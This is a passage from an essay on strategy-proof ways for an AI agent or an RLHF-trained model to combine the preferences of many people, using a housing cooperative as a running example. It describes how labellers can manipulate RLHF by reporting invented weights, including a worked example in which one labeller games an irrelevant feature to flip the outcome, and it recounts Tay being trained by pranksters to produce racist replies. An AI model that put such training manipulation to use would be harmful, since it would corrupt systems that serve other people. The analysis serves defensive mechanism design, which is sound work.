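These datasets contain only choices between two options, so no single decision had a third option that could serve as a compromise. Suppose ten members of the cooperative have to choose a colour for the stairwell. Each has a different favourite, worth 1 to that member and 0 to the other nine, and everyone values white at 0.9. The lottery never picks white, because it is nobody's favourite. Each member has a one-in-ten chance of getting their favourite, so the lottery is worth 0.1 to each on average, while white would be worth 0.9. With a hundred members and a hundred favourites, the lottery would be worth only 0.01 to each.

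The ten could agree to report white as their favourite, a misreport that the agent's designer should welcome. But if the other nine keep to the agreement, a member who breaks it and reports her true favourite gains 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01. Neighbours who trust each other probably wouldn't break the agreement for so little. A thousand strangers, each with software that looks for the best report, might, and if they all did, they would lose almost everything the agreement had gained them.

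Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever chances the designer sets, the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total for some preferences. In their proof, one person cares strongly about one matter and everyone else mildly wants the opposite, so the gains and losses cancel out in the total. Everyone also has the same slight preference on a second matter, and the decisions involve both. The best model would follow the shared preference, since nothing else changes the total. But whoever wins the lottery decides almost entirely by their preference on the first matter. The weaker the shared preference is compared with the opposing ones, the closer the lottery's share of the best total gets to zero.

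In a simpler case, one of ten members uses a wheelchair and values a lift at 100, while the other nine each value a bicycle shed at 1. The budget covers only one. Building the lift would be worth 100 in total and the shed 9. The lottery builds the lift one time in ten, so it is worth 18.1 on average, whereas a coin toss would be worth 54.5. The lottery is bad for the member who needs the lift, but a majority vote, which is also strategy-proof when there are only two options, would be worse for her because it would always build the shed.

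The four datasets don't show losses on this scale. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on what counted in a recipient's favour and differed on how much it counted. For trolley problems and chatbot responses, people disagreed more about whether a factor counted for or against an option, but neither dataset had a small group with a very strong preference opposed to that of a nearly indifferent majority.

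This is only weak evidence about agents. The estimates infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so someone whose life depends on the answer looks much like someone who just answers carefully. Most of these people were also judging cases that didn't affect them, whereas the result does affect the members of a cooperative. A need like the one for the lift is not unusual in a building with 25 households.

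### One draw or many

Suppose the agent takes 100 equally important decisions and draws a new member for each. A group with 20% of the members always wants one thing, and the rest always want another. The group will get its way about 20 times. The standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4

so the number will be between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. With a single decision, the group has a 20% chance of getting everything it wants and an 80% chance of getting nothing. If that decision can't be reversed, it has no later draws to make up for a loss.

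A hundred decisions don't help much either if one matters far more than the rest. Suppose the choice of contractor matters as much as the other 99 decisions combined. The group's share of the total value still averages 20%, but its standard deviation rises from 4 percentage points to 20.

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the average impact is the same whether the agent draws one person for all its decisions or a new person for each. But if the agent draws only once for the 100 decisions, the group gets its way either every time or never, with a standard deviation of 40 decisions, and its members would surely notice the difference.

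For separate decisions, the agent can remove this variation by shuffling the 25 ballots and working through the pile four times, so that each member decides exactly four of the 100 matters. A group of five then decides exactly 20. Members still do best by reporting honestly, because nobody's report affects whose turn it is.

Drawing a new member for each decision works badly when the decisions depend on each other. Suppose 80% of the cooperative's members want insulation on the outside walls and 20% want it on the inside, and the job takes two steps, ordering panels and hiring fitters. Every member would get some value from either type, and more from the one they prefer, but panels with the wrong fitters are worth nothing to anyone. If the agent draws a new member for each step and follows that member's preference, the panels and fitters will match only 68% of the time. In a plan with five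 such steps, all five would match only 33% of the time, and otherwise the job couldn't be finished.

The second draw also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the agent draws a member who wants inside insulation to choose the panels. If she honestly asks for inside panels, there is a 20% chance that the fitters will match, so her choice is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she asks for outside panels, the chance is 80%, and her choice is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Her best report now depends on what the other members want, which the lottery was supposed to prevent.

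The agent could instead ask the second member which fitters to hire given the panels it has already ordered. Anyone would choose the matching fitters, since a finished job is worth at least 4. The work would get done, but the first draw would decide everything. If the steps of a plan depend on each other, the agent may as well draw once for the whole plan. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem because their model adds up the effects of separate decisions, but much of an agent's work consists of plans like this one.

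### How much to leave to chance

Gibbard himself had doubts about the lottery. In his 1973 paper he objected that drawing a ballot at random "leaves too much to chance".

The objection is most serious when a few people want something that everyone else finds terrible. Suppose one of the 25 members wants the agent to spend the whole repairs budget on a lawsuit against a neighbour. She has only a 4% chance of deciding any particular matter. But if the agent makes 25 separate draws, and winning any one of them would let her start the lawsuit, she has a 64% chance of being able to start it. Under most voting rules, a proposal that 24 of the 25 members rank last would have no chance of passing.

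Using less randomness does not solve the problem. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barbera (1977) gave Gibbard's phrase a precise meaning. He proved that any rule that satisfies unanimity and doesn't leave too much to chance is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

A designer can keep the lottery and rule out lawsuits and other harmful options before anyone reports. This is probably the best answer to the objection, and I expect any real agent to need such a list of forbidden actions. But whoever writes the list has power over the outcome, and the guarantee of honesty doesn't apply to them.

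### Who is on the list

A strategy-proof rule prevents only one kind of manipulation, lying about one's own preferences. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) uses "manipulation" for any action that changes a group's combined values in a way that suits the person doing it. He sorts these actions by three questions that every designer has to answer: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, gives an example of each kind in its summary of the paper. A designer can exclude groups with opposing values, ask loaded questions, or count some people's values more than others'.

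Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie about preferences, however high the stakes, but it is especially vulnerable to manipulation of who counts. Suppose Ruth, who wants Cole, creates five false accounts that each report Cole as their favourite. If the agent hired the firm with the most first choices, Arden would still win, with ten votes to Cole's nine. Under the lottery, the false accounts raise Cole's chance from 4 in 25 (16%) to 9 in 30 (30%). Every extra account for Cole helps Ruth, whatever the other participants report, and the benefit grows with the stakes.

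A cooperative can check its members against a register, but an agent that serves the users of a website may have no such list and would need some way to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Someone could also manipulate the lottery by removing people instead of adding them. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone with opposing values so that a system built to follow the values of the living adopts the killer's. In the cooperative, denying tenants a ballot would be enough.

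The list of options also affects the odds. If somebody removes Cole, and all four of its supporters rank Birch second, Birch's chance rises from 36% to 52%. But a firm can't improve its chances by entering several times under different names, because its supporters would only split among the copies.

If Dunn wins with an 8% chance, the members can't tell from the result alone whether the draw was honest or an operator rigged it. If the lottery relies on variation in a model's responses, even an ordinary user may be able to cheat by repeating a request until the model gives the desired answer. A model that proposes Cole 16% of the time has a 58% chance of proposing Cole at least once in five attempts. To prevent this, the agent would have to treat its first answer as final, and the members would need a way to check that it had.

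Finally, someone has to set each person's chance of deciding. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever sets the chances, and they leave open who should do it. They add that pooled RLHF involves the same choice, because a developer who decides which raters to include also decides how much each group counts.

Such influence can be good. According to GCRI's summary, the campaign for women's suffrage was a manipulation, since it changed who could vote, but it was a good one. The agent can't work out for itself which changes are good, though. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers must settle these questions at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out". His later paper explains that asking the group would be circular, because the answer depends on who belongs to it. The 25 members could hold a vote or a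 lottery on whether tenants should get a ballot, but someone would first have to decide whether the tenants could take part.

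## The view that reports should be limited in what they can do

Gibbard's theorems apply when people can hold any preferences. A strategy-proof rule must then give no reason to misreport, even to a household member whose first choice is to spend the whole budget on repairs, second choice is to spend none of it on them, and last choice is to spend half. Few people have such preferences. If the agent can assume that no one in the household does, it has more strategy-proof rules to choose from, and some of them need neither a lottery nor a dictator. The agent can also limit the influence of a report, for instance by recording which of two options a person prefers and ignoring how strongly she claims to prefer it.

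### The median of five reports

The five households in the wing wanted 10, 20, 50, 60 and 70% of their budget to go to repairs. Under the *median rule*, the agent sorts the reports and uses the middle one, which is 50. If the household that wants 70 reports 100, the middle report is still 50, whereas the same lie raised the mean from 42 to 48.

That household could change the median only by reporting less than 50, which would lower the result, and it wants a higher one. The households that want 10 and 20 could only raise the median, and they want it lower. The one that wants 50 already has its ideal. Hervé Moulin established in 1980 that honesty is always a best strategy under the median rule if preferences are single-peaked, as Puppe and Rollmann (2021) recall in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. Satisfaction needn't fall evenly on both sides of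 the peak, so a household that minds overspending ten times as much as underspending still has no reason to lie.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general explanation of why a rule is safe. Other people's reports determine the menu of results a person can bring about, and a strategy-proof rule always gives her the one she likes best if she reports honestly. The household that wants 70 can move the median anywhere from 20 to 50, and an honest report gets it 50, the best available. Under the mean rule, it can get anything from 28 to 48, but an honest report gets it only 42.

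The agent can also add fixed numbers of its own, which theorists call *phantoms*, before taking the median. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, honest reports from the five households again give 50. The mean rule would give the same result if they all exaggerated as well as they could. Phantoms can also protect a minority. If four households want 100 and one wants 0, the plain median is 100, but the median with these phantoms is 80. For a budget with two items, such as repairs and everything else, *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) shows that every continuous strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and items alike is a median with phantoms.

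If each point is worth the same to every household, the plain median also gives the smallest total distance from their ideals. The five distances add up to 100 points at the median of 50, compared with 108 at 42, the mean of the honest reports. But the median ignores how much a point matters to each household. If a point is worth 3 euros to the two households under the leaking roof and 1 euro to the rest, a result of 50 costs the five a total of 160 euros, while 60 would cost them 130. To find the better result, the agent would have to ask the households how much each point matters to them, and they could then exaggerate their answers.

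Dishonest reports can also be stable. Puppe and Rollmann point out that if everyone reports the same figure, no single voter can change the result. If five households all reported 0, none could raise the result alone, even though each wants at least 10.

### Budgets with three or more items

When a budget has more than two items, the amounts chosen by the median rule may not add up to the budget. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, three voters each want to split the money equally between two of three projects, and each leaves out a different one. The reports for each project are then 50%, 50% and 0%. The median for each is 50%, so the agent would have to spend 150% of the budget.

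It could scale the medians up or down to total 100, but this gives people a new reason to lie. Another of their examples has five voters, whom we can imagine as households dividing money between the stairs, the garden and the roof.

| | Stairs | Garden | Roof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Household 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 | 100 |
| Household 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 100 |
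| Household 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Household 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 100 |
| Medians | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Result after scaling up | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 100 |

Household 1 can get exactly what it wants by reporting 35, 35 and 30. The medians for the stairs and the garden stay at 10, but the median for the roof falls to 30. These total 50, so the agent doubles each one and allocates 20, 20 and 60. The household gets the 60 it wanted for the roof by reporting 30.

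*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* solves the problem with phantoms that move. In one version for five people, the agent adds six phantoms to the reports on each item: 0, t, 2t, 3t, 4t and 5t. All the medians are zero when t is zero, and the agent raises t until they add up to 100. With the reports in the table, this happens when t is 20, and the medians are 20, 20 and 60. Household 1 now gets its ideal by telling the truth.

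This guarantee requires a stronger assumption than single-peaked preferences. Each person must judge a budget only by how much money would have to move between items to turn it into her ideal. A household that minds losing ten points from the roof far more than losing ten from the garden doesn't meet this assumption. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that rules with moving phantoms are no longer strategy-proof if people can have other single-peaked preferences. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) constructed a rule outside the moving-phantom family, so designers now have more rules to choose from than the 2019 paper provided.

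Changing the rule cannot always make up for a weaker assumption about preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Dutta, Peters and Sen about people who can have any strictly convex single-peaked preferences, which roughly means that they always prefer a compromise between two equally good budgets to either one. Under that assumption, random dictatorship is the only rule that is both strategy-proof and unanimous when there are three or more items.

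### Voting issue by issue

Much of an agent's work consists of deciding yes-or-no questions. Under *issue-by-issue voting*, the agent settles each question separately and considers only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. It can apply a simple majority to one question and a two-thirds majority to another. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategy-proof and unanimous, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and a unanimous vote always decides the question.

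In the earlier choice between two repair quotes, one was 200 euros cheaper but took three days longer. A member who would pay 100 euros to save a day prefers the faster repair, because three days are worth 300 euros to her. If she claims that a day is worth 1,000 euros, she still has one vote for the faster repair. The claim changes her vote only on other questions, such as whether to pay 500 euros to save one day. There it turns her honest no into a yes, against her own interest.

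The proof relies on *linear preferences*, which means that a person's satisfaction with an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as cost and delay, and her satisfaction with the agent is the sum of her satisfaction with each of its decisions. She then does best by voting honestly on each question, whatever happens on the others.

The features can include more than simple quantities. If a tenth day of delay is worse than the first, the designer can add the square of the delay as a feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether squared terms improved predictions of people's choices in their four datasets. They helped with choices between kidney patients, where the share of correct predictions rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. Treating these people's preferences as linear in the original features would lose only about 1% of the achievable welfare. Squared terms gave better predictions for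 only 3 of the 19 people who allocated food donations and 1 of the 200 who judged trolley problems. This only weakly supports the simpler model, because a more detailed model can easily fit noise when there are only 45 to 70 choices per person.

Even when preferences are linear, voting on each issue separately can miss agreements that would benefit everyone. Suppose Mina, Tom and Petra each propose one project, and each project gives its proposer a gain of 5 and each of the other two members a loss of 2. The committee rejects all three projects by two votes to one. If it had accepted all three, each member would have gained 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.

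Members can also trade votes. If Mina and Tom support each other's projects, each gains 3 and Petra loses 4. This can happen even though issue-by-issue voting is strategy-proof, because strategy-proofness only means that no one can gain by lying alone.

### Labellers who want to influence a model

So far, the agent has known how each person would vote. A developer who trains a model with RLHF has to infer this from a limited number of choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the people making those choices want to influence the model.

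In their setup, k labellers each compare n pairs of outputs that the developer has selected. Each labeller values an output by a weighted sum of its features, using her own weights. An honest labeller usually picks the output she values more, with some noise, while a strategic one invents different weights and answers as if they were hers. The developer trains a model on the answers, and each labeller cares only about how the finished model behaves.

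They examined two methods that estimate separate weights for each labeller or group. One maximises the behaviour's total value, and the other maximises its value to whoever is worst off. Neither is strategy-proof. To show how much damage a single labeller can do to the first method, they constructed an example that we can restate for the cooperative's 25 members.

| | Insulation | Ornament | Colour of vans |
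|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm B | 0 | 0.1 | 10.01 |
| True weights of 24 members | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of the last member | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights the last member reports | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Nobody cares about the colour of the vans. If everyone is honest, Firm A is worth 240 in total and Firm B only 0.1. The last member prefers Firm B for its small amount of ornament. Exaggerating her love of ornament wouldn't help, because even a weight of 24, the assumed maximum, would raise Firm B's total to only 2.4. But if she reports a weight of 24 on the colour of the vans, Firm B appears to be worth 240.24, and the model picks it. She gains 0.1, and the other members lose all the value they would have got from Firm A.

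This worst case requires 24 people with mild preferences, one with an extreme report, and a firm that happens to score highly on something irrelevant. A designer who saw van colour on the list of features would delete it. But a language model's features are often long lists of numbers that the model learned by itself, and it is much harder to tell which of them matter to anyone.

### The price of full strategy-proofness

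Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, where k is the number of labellers. With 25 labellers, that limit is 4%.

The proof gives each possible action its own feature. Weighted sums can then express any ranking of the actions, so the assumption of linear preferences excludes nothing and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must therefore either have a dictator or choose between only two actions. Suppose one action is worth about 1 to the dictator and nothing to the other 24 labellers, while a second is worth slightly less to the dictator and about 1 to each of the others. The method chooses the first action, which is worth about 1 in total, over the second, which is worth about 25. A method that can choose between only two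 actions does even worse when nobody wants either of them.

Their example for methods that use chance works like the stairwell colours. The labellers have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice, so it achieves about 1/k of the best total.

This part of the proof is incomplete, because it treats every strategy-proof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules. The developer could instead pick a labeller at random and take her first or second choice with equal probability. That rule is also strategy-proof, and in this example it would pick the shared second choice half the time. It does badly in other cases, such as when the shared compromise is everyone's third choice, so the bound may well be correct. But the published argument doesn't establish it for methods that use chance.

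The bound also doesn't describe a typical case. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare on Wojtowicz and colleagues' four datasets, where every choice was between two options.

### The median algorithm

To do better than this bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do and accept an approximate guarantee. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable.

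1. It estimates each labeller's weights from her own choices.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, which is narrower if she has made more choices.
3. It takes the median weight for each feature, and repeats this for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. It scores each way the model could behave by whichever of these medians makes it look worst. This is the pessimistic part.
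5. It picks the behaviour with the highest score.

Suppose one feature is brevity, and five labellers give it weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The median is 1, so the model should be brief. If the labeller at −3 answers as if her weight were −10, the median is still 1, but the average falls from 0.2 to −1.2, and a model that followed the average would become long-winded.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently. For example, it must be able to be as brief or as lengthy as possible at any level of politeness, technical detail or any other feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the set of combinations the model can reach a hyperrectangle, because it is a box with one dimension for each feature. The best behaviour is then to push each feature as far as it will go in the direction of its median weight. Only the sign of the median matters,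 so with an odd number of labellers and perfect information the algorithm takes a majority vote on each feature.

If features limit each other, the size of the median matters too, and exaggeration can pay again. Suppose the model can be brief or detailed but not both, and three labellers have these weights:

| | Brevity | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mina | 4 | 2 |
| Tom | 2 | 9 |
| Petra | 8 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

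The model chooses detail, which is worth 2 to Mina. If she answers as if her weight on brevity were 8, the median weight on brevity rises to 8 and the model chooses brevity, which is worth 4 to her. The total value to all three falls from 16 to 14.

### How approximate the guarantee is

With perfect information and independent features, honesty is exactly optimal under the algorithm. In practice, the developer has only noisy choices, and an error could make a labeller who slightly favours brevity look as if she were against it. She may therefore gain a little by answering more decisively than she feels. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is no more than

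C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, C is a constant, and κ is larger if the labeller's comparisons don't cover the range of possible behaviours well. If each labeller makes four times as many comparisons, the limit halves. But as with ε-strategy-proofness, higher stakes weaken the protection, because C grows steeply with the strength of people's preferences. If the most an output can be worth rises from 1 to 5, C grows about thirtyfold, because people with strong preferences almost always choose the same way and their choices reveal little about the exact weights.

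Labellers still have a reason to exaggerate, but doing so does little harm. A labeller cannot gain by reversing the direction of a preference, and overstating its strength makes the algorithm less likely to misread that direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore derive the same limit on lost welfare whether labellers are honest or follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

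One part of that limit shrinks as the number of labellers grows, while another increases in proportion to that number. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the developer needs eight times as many comparisons in total.

They conclude that with enough labellers and enough comparisons, the model approaches the best possible total welfare. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more labellers join, which is true if preferences are symmetric around the average but not if they are skewed. In the example of the ten members choosing between a lift and a bicycle shed, nine have a weight of −1 on the lift and one has a weight of 100. The average is 9.1 and the median is −1, so the algorithm chooses the shed. It would do the same for ten thousand members with the same split.

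### Is RLHF open to manipulation or not?

Kleine Buening and colleagues find that existing RLHF methods are not strategy-proof. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF becomes strategy-proof as the noise in people's choices disappears. These findings can both be true because they concern different methods and conditions.

The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined estimate how strongly each labeller feels and use that strength when they combine the results, so one member's invented weight of 24 could outweigh 24 people with a weight of 1. Pooled RLHF instead fits one model to all the choices, so a labeller's influence on a question cannot exceed her share of the answers to it, however strongly she claims to feel.

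Noise also matters because it lets choices reveal how strongly a labeller prefers an answer. Suppose Lena values one answer one unit above another and picks it 73% of the time. If she acts as if the difference were three units, she picks it 95% of the time. If she is one of 25 equally active labellers in pooled RLHF, this raises the answer's average share of the choices by about 0.9 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy choices a labeller always gains by exaggerating a little more, so there is no best report. Without noise, Lena would already pick her preferred answer every time, so she could not exaggerate by picking it more often.

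Real choices are noisy. In the kidney data, people changed their answers to 6.9% of repeated questions. The two papers therefore agree that people can gain by exaggerating when labels are realistic. They differ on how much. For pooled RLHF, the gain is small if people have a clear preference on every question.

How the model uses its scores also matters. The methods in the 2025 paper always choose the action with the highest score, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model samples its response. Under the Borda count, Petra's lie likewise helped her when the firm with the most points got the job, but not when the points only set each firm's chances. The comparison is close because the usual training objectives for RLHF work as an implicit Borda count, as An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

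A developer who trains a model by pooled RLHF and then sets it to always choose the top-scored action therefore loses the guarantee, even if the labels contain no noise. The model uses a single set of weights for all questions, so a labeller may be able to change a close decision by answering other questions falsely. If the developer keeps the sampling, the noise-free limit can be random dictatorship, and the cooperative's agent would then choose its contractor by lottery.

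### Decisions that come in bundles

The strongest objection to this approach is that agents often choose between actions that don't fit on a scale and don't divide into separate questions. Hiring Arden means accepting Arden's price, starting date, materials and reputation together. If the agent lines up the four firms by price and assumes that each member has a favourite price and likes firms less as their prices move away from it in either direction, it allows for only 8 of the 24 possible rankings. A member who cares about quality may well hold one of the other 16.

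Even preferences over the repairs budget may not be single-peaked. Suppose the household that wants 70 needs a new roof that costs exactly that much. It would regard any smaller budget as wasted, so below 70 it prefers the lowest figure possible. Honest reports give a median of 50. If the household reports 0, the median drops to 20, which avoids 30 points of spending it considers useless. The agent can't detect this from the reports, because each one is a single number that doesn't show how the household ranks the other figures.

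Issue-by-issue voting has the same weakness. Suppose the committee votes separately on whether to install solar panels and whether to buy a battery. Mina wants both, but would rather have neither than just one, which she thinks would be a waste of money. Tom wants only the panels, and Petra wants neither. If everyone votes for their favourite combination, the panels win two to one and the battery loses two to one, so the committee buys only the panels. If Mina votes against the panels instead, the committee buys nothing, which she prefers. Her best vote on the panels therefore depends on what she expects to happen to the battery.

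A designer could make Mina's preferences linear again by adding "both together" as another feature. But the agent can't buy both without buying the panels, so it can no longer adjust each feature independently, as the median algorithm requires. Issue-by-issue voting still fails too, because the value of the new feature depends on two votes.

The data cannot show how common such preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried adding combinations of features to their model of the trolley problems, and its predictions got worse. But with about 69 choices per person and 190 possible pairs of features, they would have had little chance of finding the combinations that affected people's choices. Those choices also concerned separate imaginary accidents, while an agent that plans a renovation makes decisions that affect each other.

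The committee could instead vote on whole packages: both, panels only, battery only or neither. Members could then rank the four packages in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply again. With ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,024 packages.

A more practical arrangement is to bundle only the questions that depend on each other and vote on the rest separately. Somebody then has to decide which questions belong together. If the agent asks the members, Mina will want to bundle the panels with the battery. Tom gets exactly what he wants from two separate votes, so he has a reason to claim the questions are unrelated.

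## The view that misreporting should cost the reporter

Under the rules discussed so far, people lose nothing by making a false report except the effort of inventing it. If Tom tells the agent that the panels and the battery are unrelated and the agent doesn't believe him, he is no worse off. High stakes on the agent's action tempt people to misreport, but a designer could counter this by giving them a high stake in the report itself. In the earlier condition for when a misreport is worthwhile, this means making the cost of lying, c, grow with the gain.

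Economists have studied costly misreporting since the 1980s, as *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) recounts. In AI alignment, the idea seems to originate with Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. An assistance game models a robot that helps a person whose preferences it has to infer from her behaviour. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one robot helps several people who want different things.

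### Demonstrations as reports

In their main case, each person reports her values by demonstrating how she would do a task while the robot watches. The robot infers what people value and acts to maximize the total value for all of them. Each person chooses among finitely many demonstrations, so Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies. If everyone has a best demonstration whatever the others do, the robot must use a mixture of unilateral and duple procedures.

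Fickinger and colleagues also worked out how to manipulate *feature matching*, a common way of learning from demonstrations. The robot describes behaviour by counting features, such as the number of steps a person takes on each kind of square in a grid. It then looks for behaviour whose expected counts match the average across all the demonstrations. This is the mean rule again, so a person can exaggerate as the five households did with the repairs budget, by acting as if she likes or dislikes a feature more than she does. The grid may not allow the exact count she needs, so she gets as close as she can. A computer can find the best demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent manipulation.

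Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, simulated two people on a grid of 30 squares. The second person cared about two features, and did best by demonstrating honestly if the first person cared only about one of them, but did better with a misleading demonstration if the first cared only about a third feature.

### Work whose results people keep

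The proposed remedy is to learn from real work and let people keep the results. A person then chooses her demonstration to maximise

β · (value of her own work to her) + (value of the robot's action to her)

where β is how much the results of her own work matter compared with what the robot does later. The paper calls an arrangement with a high β *collegial*.

Suppose each member of the cooperative first hires a firm for a job in their own flat, and the agent then hires the most popular firm for the whole building. As in the ordinary vote, Ruth can gain 2.5 on the building by backing Birch instead of Cole. But she now has to hire Birch for her flat too, where the job is worth 7 to her instead of 10. She loses 3β, so she does better to be honest if β is above 0.83. Oskar would gain only 0.5 and lose 7β, so he does better to be honest if β is above 0.07.

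If all values are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is best under any rule once β is greater than M. A person who doesn't demonstrate her favourite loses at least 1 on her own work, which counts β times, and the robot's action can't be worth more than M to her. For values that aren't whole numbers, the condition is

β > M / γ

where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. Fickinger and colleagues state both conditions without proof, and this reasoning works only if the robot makes a single choice. If the robot takes T steps, each worth up to M, then a lie could gain up to T · M, and β might have to be T times larger.

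A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote on three options. The option with the most votes wins, a random draw breaks ties, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. One third of all possible sets of values would give a person a reason to lie in some situation when β is 0, but only one ninth would when β is 1.

To see why, let a and b be a person's values for her first and second choices, and suppose the other two vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. A vote for her second choice makes it win, which is worth b. Lying therefore pays if b is above 1/3. When β is 1, she also has to accept her second choice in her own work, so lying pays only if 2b is greater than a + 1/3. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives a manipulable share of

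1 / (3 · (2β + 1))

which is about 1.6% when β is 10. It never reaches zero, because some people like their top two options almost equally. The calculation also treats all sets of values as equally common, which real preferences needn't be.

### How much the work has to matter

The β needed for a full guarantee may be very large. If one member values her two favourite firms at 10 and 9.9, M/γ is 100. About 99% of the weight would then be on her own work and 1% on what the agent does, which would leave little reason to have an agent.

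People use agents because a little instruction can produce a lot of work, and this makes β small. If the job in Ruth's flat matters one twentieth as much as the building, she loses 0.15 by hiring the wrong firm for it and still gains 2.5. Fickinger and colleagues note in the earlier version that demonstrations carry less weight the more often the robot acts afterwards. Higher stakes for the agent's action therefore weaken this protection unless the stakes for people's own work rise too.

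Asking for more demonstrations can help. In the earlier version, each person demonstrates T times before the robot acts once, and the robot counts her most frequent choice as her vote. To cast a false vote, she has to lie in at least half of her demonstrations. If each lie costs her at least ε and the robot's action is worth at most C to her, honesty is best when

T > 2C / ε

Seven demonstrations per person are enough when the maximum value is 10 and the gap between first and second choices is 3. If the gap is only 0.1, each person would need more than 200. While people are demonstrating, nobody is acting for the group as a whole.

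In a later grid simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above 100, and the total value for both people then rose considerably. This threshold isn't comparable with the bounds above, because the simulated demonstrator weighed her reward against a squared distance from her target counts, not against the value of the robot's action.

### Tay and the cost of being seen

Fickinger and colleagues use Tay as a real example of manipulation. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from people's tweets. According to the paper, pranksters took less than 24 hours to train it to mix racist comments into its replies. Fickinger and colleagues attribute the failure to three problems. First, users knew they could influence the system. Second, Microsoft wanted the bot to imitate a normal person, while users wanted entertainment. Third, the pranksters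 wanted offensive entertainment that other users did not, and got it by sending a great many extreme messages.

They argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because posting abuse there has consequences. This is plausible for casual pranks, but it differs from letting people keep the results of their work. Hiring the wrong plumber hurts Ruth only because she prefers another one. A racist post from a work account hurts its author whether or not they mean it, and so does a sincere but unpopular opinion. An agent that learned from such accounts would probably encounter fewer pranks, but also fewer honest reports of views that people are afraid to express at work.

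### What real work can show

Real work reveals preferences only about things people already do. The members hire plumbers for their flats, but most have never renovated a building, and nothing they do at home shows how much of a common budget they want to spend on a shared roof. Their choices also depend on what they can afford, so a household that always hires the cheapest firm may be short of money.

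Even for familiar tasks, a demonstration shows only a person's favourite, so the robot can miss a compromise that is nobody's first choice, like the white stairwell. To learn what else people like, Fickinger and colleagues propose that they take turns choosing actions, with each person getting the reward from an action only the first time she chooses it. If she prefers to get larger rewards sooner, she chooses actions in order of preference, starting with her favourite. An action earns 1 point from each person who chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. Half the time the robot picks an action with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it picks one at random.

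They prove a limit on how much value this loses in the worst case, and the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of options. In the hiring committee's case, though, Dunn would get the job 18.5% of the time, even though all three members rank Dunn last. The procedure would also be strategy-proof if members only wrote down their rankings, because each rank earns a fixed number of points, as in the randomized Borda rule. The lottery alone would therefore keep members honest, without any stake in their own work.

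No published experiment seems to have tested the collegial remedy with people. Recent work on assistance games often avoids the problem of misreporting by studying only one person. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, so the human has no reason to mislead the assistant.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their ordinary behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used a music player for two five-minute sessions. The songs were random, but before the second session the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used likes and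 dislikes 1.9 times as much as the second. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour to algorithms in everyday life, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

Skipping a good song means missing it, but evidently that isn't enough to stop people from doing it. The experiment is only a partial test, though, because the stakes were low, participants weren't competing with one another, and someone who pressed "like" more often may just have been trying to express her real taste more clearly.

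### Paying for the loss a report causes

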